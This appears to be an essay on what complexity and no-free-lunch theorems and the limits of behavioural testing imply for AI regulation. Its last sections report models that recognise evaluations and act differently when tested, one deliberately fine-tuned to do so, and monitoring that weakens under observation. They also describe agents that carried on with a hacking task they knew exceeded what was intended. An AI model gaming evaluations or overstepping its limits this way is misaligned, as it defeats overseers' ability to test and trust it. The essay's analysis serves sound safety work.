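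Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to imitating human behaviour, and a machine can outperform people without behaving like them. A program can produce a 250,000-page proof that no human mathematician would write, or win at Go in a style no human would choose. An AI system that "deviates substantially from human behaviour", as van Rooij and colleagues expect, might be harder to supervise because of that difference. Their theorem therefore gives lawmakers no reason to worry less about AI, although they are right that nobody has proved general AI to be inevitable.

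Complexity theory has also encouraged pessimism about AI in mathematics. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) revives an argument from the 1970s, when early hopes for automated theorem proving faded because the number of possibilities grew explosively. It concludes that one of mathematicians' main aims will remain almost as hard to reach with AI as without it. Finding proofs is still as hard in the worst case as it was in 2024, but mathematicians don't choose their questions to be the worst case. The results of 2026 show that worst-case difficulty is a poor predictor of how AI does on the questions they do ask.

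### Verifying neural networks

The same distinction matters when people use hardness results to argue that nobody can verify an AI system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several such results. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. Agarwal (2026) found that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for networks that pass signals straight from input to output, and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

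The difficulty in Katz's networks comes from components called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative numbers with zero. If an auditor knows which ReLUs receive a positive number, the rest of the problem is easy. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, far too many to check one by one.

Stopping at the theorem would repeat the travelling-salesman mistake. The same paper, by Katz and colleagues, also presented Reluplex, a tool that avoids most of the patterns by splitting a case in two only when it has to. They used it to prove safety properties of experimental networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Current language models are vastly larger, and nobody has verified a comparable property of a whole model, but the theorem alone doesn't show that this is impossible for a given model.

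Among the papers Großmann cites, Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the boldest claims, beginning with a section entitled "A Proof of Logical Impossibility". As Großmann describes it, the paper's result on verification is narrower: in some settings, checking whether a sufficiently flexible policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. This means that one unsafe input is enough to show quickly that a policy fails, but there is no known short proof of safety for every policy that passes. Another of Yao's theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random would almost never be safe. This doesn't show that developers can't find a safe policy, because they don't pick policies at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among all the numbers on a line.

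Großmann also cites results showing that, in the worst case, filtering a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content is computationally intractable.

He uses all this to support the claim that alignment "is not solvable". In the text he is more careful, calling the verification results worst-case and granting that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He sensibly advises treating AI safety as continuing work that also involves institutions and politics, but this advice depends more on his observations that values change and that rare failures add up at large scale than on NP-hardness. For a regulator, the hardness results are mainly a reason not to promise a single procedure that certifies every system, and to favour components small or simple enough for existing tools to verify.

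### Theorems that rest on conjectures

Most hardness results are conditional. They show that a problem has no fast method if some conjecture is true, and that conjecture may be false. One of the most widely used conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026.

ETH concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each clause of the formula involves three variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the hypothesis that for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for formulas with *n* variables. Researchers introduced it in 1999 because it had many consequences. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of people who all know one another takes time exponential in the number of people.

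OpenAI's AI system found a method whose running-time exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a constant factor. For every fixed *c* > 0, this is less than *cn* once *n* is large enough, so ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes another from a month later.

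The practical gain is small so far. With natural logarithms and without the constant factor, the multiplier of *n* in the exponent falls only from about 0.74 at a thousand variables to 0.67 at a billion. But results that assumed ETH can no longer rely on it. They are still correct as conditional statements, and some of their conclusions may still be true for other reasons.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was a much stronger claim than that P and NP differ, so its failure does not refute the weaker claim, and P versus NP remains open. The NP-hardness results about neural networks and AI-by-Learning do not depend on ETH.

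The refutation does, however, expose a gap in how people use NP-hardness. Van Rooij and colleagues write that attempts to scale up learning will necessarily consume "an *astronomical* amount of resources". If P and NP differ, no method can solve an NP-hard problem in a running time that stays below a fixed power of *n*. This still allows a running time such as *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, which eventually outgrows every fixed power. With logarithms to base 2 and *n* = 100, this is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, or less than six hours at a billion steps a second. Nobody has found a method that fast for an NP-hard problem, and one would astonish most experts. But getting from "not tractable" to "astronomical" requires a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and ETH was the standard one.

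Experts had understandable reasons to believe such conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note, written two years before the refutation, about why people think P and NP differ. One reason is that many researchers had tried and failed to find fast methods, which the note says "is not mathematical evidence". A more persuasive reason is that a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP. For two other popular conjectures, the note offers no comparable argument, only years of failed attempts. AI systems can now make a very large number of new attempts, so past failure is weaker evidence than it was.

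Conditional results can also gain support. In the same month, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Many theorems about the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions had assumed this conjecture, and they now assume only that P and NP differ. A technical standard that relies on a hardness result should therefore name the conjecture behind it, so that the standard's drafters know what to revise when someone proves or disproves that conjecture.

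## No-free-lunch theorems and the possibility of general intelligence

Learning algorithms use cases they have seen to predict cases they have not. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all such algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* reports that some people conclude from this that fully general intelligence is impossible, so worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are overblown. Unlike many hardness results, the theorems do not rely on an unproved conjecture, but they do depend on the uniform averaging.

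### What the theorems state

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem about supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a precise statement for labels that are either "yes" or "no". There are finitely many possible inputs, and the algorithm has seen labels for only some of them. If every possible way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the remaining inputs.

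An example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. If each input is labelled "yes" or "no", there are eight possible labelling rules. Once an algorithm is given the label "yes" for both A and B, two rules remain, one that labels C "yes" and one that labels it "no". If these two rules are equally likely, any guess about C has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true for any other labels of A and B.

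Now suppose someone has reason to think that the labels are often all the same. They might put half of the prior weight on the two constant rules and spread the other half evenly over all eight rules.

| Labels of A, B and C | Equal weights | Extra weight on constant rules |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1/8 | 5/16 |
| yes, yes, no | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| no, no, no | 1/8 | 5/16 |
| no, no, yes | 1/8 | 1/16 |
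| Each of the other four rules | 1/8 | 1/16 |

After two "yes" labels, the remaining rules have weights of 5/16 and 1/16, so the chance of a third "yes" is 5/6. Suppose two algorithms both guess "yes" for C when A and B have different labels. When A and B have the same label, one algorithm guesses that label for C and the other guesses the opposite. With these weights, the first is right about C 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. With equal weights, each is right half the time.

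When all histories are weighted equally, the algorithms have the same distribution of scores as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 128 possible methods and eight possible histories. Every method makes three correct predictions in one history, two in three histories, one in three histories, and none in the remaining history.

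Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about optimisation in 1997. Here an algorithm looks for an input with a good value by trying inputs one at a time. The inputs and values are finite in number, the algorithm never tries the same input twice, and its score Φ depends only on the values it has found. For any two algorithms *A* and *B*, and any number of tries *m*, the theorem states that

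Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where E is the expected score and the sum runs over every function *f* that assigns values to inputs.

Suppose each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, and a searcher may open two. Across the eight possible arrangements, the searcher finds two coins in two cases, one coin in four and none in two. These counts are the same whichever drawers the searcher opens and in whatever order, even if the searcher looks in the first drawer before choosing the second. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example that, over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that looks for low ground by walking downhill does no better than one that walks uphill.

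### Why the weighting matters

In real landscapes, the height of one point is a good guide to the height of the next, but it wouldn't be if all the heights were shuffled at random. Igel and Toussaint state this precisely in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a set of equally likely functions, all search algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always produces another function in the set.

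Suppose exactly one of three drawers holds a coin, and each is equally likely to be the one. The set of possible arrangements is closed, meaning that swapping the contents of any two drawers always gives another arrangement in the set, and every search order is equally good. If the coin is never in the third drawer, the set is not closed, and it is better to start with one of the other two. Closed sets are rare. If each drawer may or may not hold a coin, three drawers have eight possible arrangements, which form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With four drawers, only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set.

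The single coin also illustrates Wolpert's warning that a non-uniform world does not by itself favor one algorithm over another. Five of the eight arrangements have no weight, so the weighting is far from uniform, yet no search order is better than another. An algorithm does well only if its assumptions fit the problems it will meet. Wolpert expresses this as a sum over all functions, where each term is the probability of meeting a function multiplied by a number describing how the algorithm performs on it.

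Wolpert also writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution, which he treats as a tool for comparing algorithms. But in his 1996 paper he had argued that people have no formal justification for using an algorithm unless they show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this gets the burden of proof backwards. Giving every labelling equal weight already assumes that learning from examples is impossible, and Wolpert never justified that assumption. He had tried to defend it by averaging over all possible weightings and showing that the algorithms still perform equally. But that average gives every weighting equal weight, so the same objection applies to it.

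Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker statement that doesn't require weighting the possible situations. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. This worst-case result rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't imply that all learners are equivalent or establish how often a good learner will encounter such a situation.

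### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion would begin with an AI slightly better than people at solving problems. It would design a better AI, which would design a better one still. Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence. As an argument against an explosion, this needs five steps:

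1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving algorithm beats chance.
2. A general intelligence would have to beat chance on that average.
3. So there is no general intelligence.
4. An AI that set off an intelligence explosion would have to be generally intelligent in this sense.
5. So there can be no intelligence explosion.

Step 1 is the theorem. Steps 2 and 4 make up the linking premise, and both are doubtful. People who fear an intelligence explosion don't claim that a machine would predict random sequences better than chance. Designing AI systems is only one kind of work, and a machine could do it superbly while failing at almost every problem the theorem averages over.

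Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) concentrates on step 2. It considers a coin that may be biased. If every sequence of flips is equally likely in advance, then even after a thousand heads in a row, the chance of another head is one half. Laplace's rule of succession is more useful. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) that the next flip lands heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds.

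This rule also weights sequences unequally. For three flips, it gives each of the two constant sequences a probability of 1/4 and each of the six others 1/12. It therefore does worse than guessing in worlds where patterns tend to break as soon as they appear. But it learns any fixed bias, and Yudkowsky points out that it loses very little if the coin is fair.

He then ranks predictors by generality. One that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin and can also learn the biases of others. A person can spot a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. People are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and were able to walk on the Moon because physics works there as it does on Earth. The fact that nobody could function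 in a universe where the past was no guide to the future has no bearing on AI in this one.

Chollet has since made much the same qualification in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which explains that "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution, which does not describe the tasks relevant to our universe. He still doubts that human intelligence is universal and thinks tests of intelligence make sense only relative to human values. These are reasonable views about measurement, and they don't rule out an intelligence explosion.

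If every environment counts equally, no learner performs well in all or even most of them. With 100 unseen yes-or-no labels, for example, any learner gets 60 or more right under fewer than 3 percent of the possible labellings. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because an AI needs to perform well only in most environments, not in all of them. This popular reply works only if "most" means most of the environments that a machine is likely to meet.

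### The structure of real data

Yudkowsky assumes in his reply that the world is full of simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this assumption on data used in machine learning. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Random strings are almost never compressible. The chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter than a random string can print it is at most about 1.6 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

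Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on standard collections of photographs and on tables of data, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. For the photographs and most of the tables, the compressed labels took up much less space than the originals, even counting the network and the code needed to run it. The researchers could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels came from the theorem's uniform distribution.

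"The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in ..." tests whether data from different subjects share the same kind of structure. One experiment turned each row of tables on matters such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per entry, and fed the images to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned even though neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, and a mathematical bound based on the networks' simplicity explained most of their accuracy. GPT-3, an early large language model, also assigned much higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones, and even untrained language models with random settings favoured simple sequences.

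People seldom publish datasets with nothing to learn in them, so Goldblum and colleagues' sample probably overstates how orderly the world is. But AI is mostly used on problems where people expect to find a pattern, and for those the sample is a fair guide. Giving simple functions more weight doesn't always produce a large advantage, either. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that it lets some search algorithms beat others when the search space is large enough, but perhaps only slightly.

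The history of the field supports the same conclusion as these experiments. Goldblum and colleagues write that engineers once built separate tools for recognising objects in images and finding topics in documents, then replaced them with neural networks. One kind of network, the transformer, now handles both tasks.

Single trained models have become general too. People use Claude to write software and draft letters, and it also helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that current language models perform comparably to human experts in several fields, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol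 Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs is hard to reconcile with the Riemann hypothesis proof. Theorems about uniform averages have not prevented models from becoming this general, though how much more general they will become is an open question.

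### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". He said that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised, and that "we suck" at chess. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

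In the remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis is the one who brings up the no-free-lunch theorem, conceding that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns. But he argues that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

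Taken literally, the last claim is too strong. For any predictor that always produces an answer, someone can use the method of Turing's proof to write a program that outputs the opposite of each bit the predictor expects. The program's output is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. The ability to run any program is different from the ability to work out from examples which program is producing them. Still, someone has to construct such a sequence against a particular predictor, and its existence doesn't prevent a machine from learning chemistry or law.

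Two months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, did use the theorem. It argues that any definition of AGI that covers everything computable sets an infeasible requirement, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. That criticism is fair. A law that defined AGI as the ability to solve every computable problem would never apply to any system.

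They then give the theorem a second meaning. They write that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will reasonably outperform one that spreads its energy over infinitely many. This may be true, but it is a different argument, because the no-free-lunch theorems concern an algorithm's assumptions, not its energy use. When all problems count equally, a specialist does no better than a generalist.

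Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should use one AI for folding proteins and a different one for folding laundry. The theorem does not support this. A system that is good at both tasks has to do worse than chance on some other problems, but these can be meaningless labellings that nobody will want to predict. Their better evidence is practical. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold owed its success at predicting protein structures to a design made for that purpose. But they accept that a single system could match a specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. That internal specialisation would make little difference to someone worried about what the system can do.

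Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. Such a system would worry the people who want to ban superintelligence at least as much as AGI does. LeCun's reason for being less worried is that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. This is a claim about motives and has nothing to do with the theorem.

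### Values, benchmarks and unpredictability

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that because of the no-free-lunch theorem, predictive accuracy is not enough to favour one theory over another. In her view, the natural way to choose is to use non-epistemic values, such as moral or social aims. If this applies to scientific theories, it also applies to the choice of a learning algorithm, and a regulator could not treat that choice as purely technical.

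A problem with the argument is that it relies on equal weights, which also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the options are that a patient is ill or healthy, equal weights make the chance of illness one half. If the options are instead a viral illness, a bacterial illness and good health, equal weights make it two thirds. Anyone who insists that one description is right is already making an assumption about the problem.

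Values wouldn't restore accuracy under the theorem's conditions either, because an algorithm chosen for moral reasons would also be right half the time. They could only help someone choose between equally accurate algorithms. A better argument for Dotan's conclusion is that a hospital choosing between two equally accurate cancer tests has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour. That is a value judgement whether or not all learning algorithms are equal on average.

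The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out giving every system the same benchmark or safety test. Safety agencies drive very different cars into the same kind of barrier, and the results are useful because real crashes resemble the test. The theorem does rule out using test results to draw conclusions about problems that may have nothing in common with those in the test. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that studies in optimisation research usually compare a few algorithms on fewer than 100 benchmark problems, so their results are essentially rankings on those problems.

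Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, in which researchers hold back part of their data and choose the algorithm that does best on it. In anti-cross-validation, they would choose the one that does worst. If all possible problems are weighted equally, the two methods do equally well on average. Yet nobody would use anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert observes that the assumption behind cross-validation is undisputed, even though it is hard to write down. Contests that rank algorithms on hidden test data rely on the same assumption, as does any regulator who prefers a model that passed its safety tests to one that failed.

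Goldfeder and colleagues also object to benchmarks because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. They regard testing skills one at a time as a "Sisyphean endeavor" and would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. Somebody would still have to choose those tasks, and the result would again hold only for similar ones.

People who think AI is dangerous can overuse the theorems as well. Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that the theorems can be the basis of "a vast number of induction-based impossibilities", and give unpredictability as an example. If they mean that nobody can learn to predict an AI's behaviour from what it has done before, they need the same assumption as Chollet's argument, that all patterns of behaviour are equally likely. They acknowledge that free lunches exist when problems have more structure. Developers train AI systems on structured data to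 do particular kinds of things, so the systems' behaviour has a good deal of structure too, though perhaps not enough for safety.

### Declaring the assumptions

The theorems do not rule out AI that is general enough to be dangerous. A machine could do great harm if it were very good at writing software, finding security flaws and persuading people, and these skills cover a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof that human-like AI is intractable is limited in a similar way, because it applies to methods that must succeed on every source of data. The theorems also do not make regulation futile. If past tests were no guide to future behaviour, testing brakes and medicines would be pointless too.

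The theorems still matter to regulators because every guarantee about a learned system depends on assumptions about where people will use it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how useful guarantees are possible despite the theorems. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of rules the user thinks are worth trying. The theory can then show that an algorithm finds nearly the best rule in that set, but not that the set contains a good one.

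Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay, and decides in advance to consider 1,000 rules, each with a different income threshold. Goldblum and colleagues state a standard bound for such cases:

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *P* is the weight the bank gave the chosen rule before seeing the data, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *n* is the number of past borrowers. With 1,000 equally weighted rules, 10,000 borrowers and a *δ* of 1 percent, the last term is about 0.024. So the bank can be 99 percent confident that the rule's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points above the error it measured.

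This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because the bound doesn't limit the measured error. If repayment were random, every rule would be wrong about half the time on the bank's own records. Wolpert's subtler objection is that results of this kind treat the true pattern as fixed and average over the data the bank might have collected, whereas the bank has one set of data and doesn't know the pattern. To work out a rule's likely error given the data it has, the bank needs an assumption about which patterns are likely.

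The bound also assumes that the past borrowers are independent random draws from the same population as future ones. A bank that cites the 2.4 points should therefore state who the borrowers were and when they borrowed. The figure is unreliable if the bank starts lending to students or the economy enters a recession. A supervisor can check this statement against the loans the bank makes.

A weaker guarantee can hold without assumptions about the world. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends meta-induction, a method that combines several forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with better records. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), he rejects Wolpert's claim that meta-induction favours one particular prior distribution. With ten forecasters and 10,000 predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, a good version of the method will have an average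 error at most about 0.011 above that of the best forecaster, whatever the sequence of events. However, if all ten forecasters are useless, the combined forecast will be useless too.

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, but it can state the assumptions behind each safety claim. If a company reports that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with building weapons, it should state which languages the requests were in, whether they came in single messages or long conversations, and whether their authors were trying to get around the refusals. A regulator can then require new tests before the company relies on the figure under other conditions.

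Some assumptions are harder to check because no data could confirm them. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes a related no-free-lunch result about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or may hate tea and reliably choose badly. Both accounts fit every order the person will ever place, and they are about equally simple, so the preference for simplicity that helps with photographs and airline delays does not help here. People can usually tell what others want because they already assume a good deal about how humans think and make mistakes. A developer who claims that a system has learned its users' wishes from their behaviour should state the assumptions made about their mistakes, since more records of the same behaviour cannot show whether those assumptions are correct.

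## Limits on testing and accuracy

A regulator who cannot prove how an AI system will behave can still test it, but tests cover only some conditions, and the system may behave differently in others. Speed cameras record the same behavior from a driver who slows down only for them as from one who always keeps to the limit, however long the police collect data. Several recent theorems formalize this problem for AI, and others conclude that language models must sometimes make false statements.

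### Systems that no test can tell apart

Suppose an evaluator observes a system in a finite set of interactions, and the system can pick up a signal that it may be under evaluation, such as the style of the prompts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in that finite set of interactions.
2. The possible systems include some that act on the signal.
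3. Two of the possible systems behave identically in every evaluated interaction but differently elsewhere.

His theorem states that no test confined to those interactions can tell the two systems apart. The proof is short because the result follows almost immediately from the third assumption. Systems that behave identically under test have the same chance of producing any given test record, so any way of reading the records gives both systems the same chance of any given verdict.

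Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Its practical relevance depends on whether real models resemble his pair. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Such models are therefore easy to make on purpose, but the experiment does not establish how often ordinary training produces them.

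*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the system can detect a test. It considers a checker that never approves a misaligned system and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Such a checker can run only finitely many tests. The paper assumes that, for any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers to all of them. The checker must therefore reject both, including the aligned one.

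Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a fixed threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between those values. An auditor who tests 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 gets "yes" from both every time, so the auditor cannot approve either.

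But an auditor who knows the rule would test 0.05. A "yes" means the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned, so this one test settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of good systems rejected depends on someone placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the auditor has chosen the tests. Auditors of language models are just as badly placed, because nobody knows in advance which inputs are dangerous.

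The proof also covers only what an auditor can learn from the system's answers. An auditor who could open the program and read the threshold would need no tests. Agarwal's own experiment partly does this, using a method that calculates limits on the output directly from the weights of a network with 32 hidden units. The method certified the required output on up to 49 percent of the intended region but was inconclusive once the region checked reached 64 percent. Even the partial certificate covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of tests could do. Nobody can yet do the same for the safety of a large language model, but this is a limit of current methods, and Agarwal's theorem about finite observations does not show that it is permanent.

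### What a clean test record is worth

Statisticians have long dealt with finite evidence by estimating how often a system fails instead of trying to show that it never will. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

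A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough, because a system used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

| Average number of failures to rule out, at a million uses a day | Tests needed without a single failure, for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 a day | 3,000 |
| More than 1 a day | 3 million |
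| More than 1 a year | 1.1 billion |

A failure rate also treats all failures alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9 percent is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. A thousand clumsy summaries a day would do far less harm than a thousand sets of instructions for making a nerve agent. A regulator therefore needs a separate limit for each serious kind of failure.

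The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of actual use and that the system does not behave differently when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far the second assumption can fail. The less a system can learn about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use.

Suppose a tenth of real conversations contain something that never appears in the tests, such as a reference to last week's news. Given an equal mix of tests and real conversations, the best possible guess about which is which would be right only 55 percent of the time, so the probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and use by at most 10 percentage points. But a system that misbehaved whenever such content appeared would fail in 10 percent of real conversations and never in a test. That is 100 times the 0.1 percent failure rate that 3,000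 clean tests seemed to rule out.

### Evidence on both assumptions

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt both assumptions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

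A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Developers train their models on published text that includes papers about evaluations, so a similar effect could arise unintentionally. Kale and colleagues found in the same year that monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew they were being observed.

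Großmann gives two examples that bear on whether tests resemble use. He reports that tools for detecting malicious instructions performed near chance on attacks that manipulate the surrounding context. He also describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended but carried on. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it", and a test of a single agent would not have included those peers.

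An auditor can make both assumptions more plausible by checking a random sample of real uses, much as a tax authority audits a random sample of returns. A sample drawn this way resembles real use, and the system cannot single out the conversations that will be audited if nothing distinguishes them from the rest. However, any failure the auditor finds has already happened to somebody. That is tolerable for bad travel advice but not for a failure that could kill thousands of people, so sampling cannot replace testing before release.

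### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from graded claims. It rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and is unknown to the company as "very unlikely". It separately considers "context-dependent" misalignment, essentially the problem in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, and rates the expected harm from severe cases as low. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

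METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

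None of these doubts comes from a theorem. Jurkovic and colleagues criticised particular pieces of evidence that Anthropic could improve, whereas an indistinguishability result would apply equally to the best and worst risk reports a company could write. Their review was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Earlier that year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also accepted that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

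A judgement that models are safe because their capabilities are limited stops holding as the models improve. Regulators will then need better evidence about the models' aims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for providing it. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those benchmarks. She also points out that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. A law could help by specifying what a risk report must contain.

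### Crash tests and unpredictable answers

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks cannot give lawmakers the assurance they want. It compares AI with cars and medicines. American regulators crash-test cars at 35 miles an hour, and they can infer from Newton's second law that a car that protects its passengers at that speed will also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning has no comparable causal theory, so a model's success on tested requests does not guarantee success on others.

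The paper gives the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In its six-item benchmark, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. A model could score perfectly by refusing anything with "help" in it, and then explain bomb-making to a child who asked without using that word. The paper concludes that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark "regardless of its size, is indicative of future behavior".

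This claim is too strong. If only a tenth of the dangerous requests that children actually make lack the word "help", thirty chosen at random would expose the shortcut about 96 percent of the time. The auditor needs to sample the requests fairly but doesn't need to know how the model works. Many medicines passed their trials before anyone understood why they worked. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that this reasoning fails when the requests change or when someone searches for phrasing that gets through, and both happen to popular chatbots.

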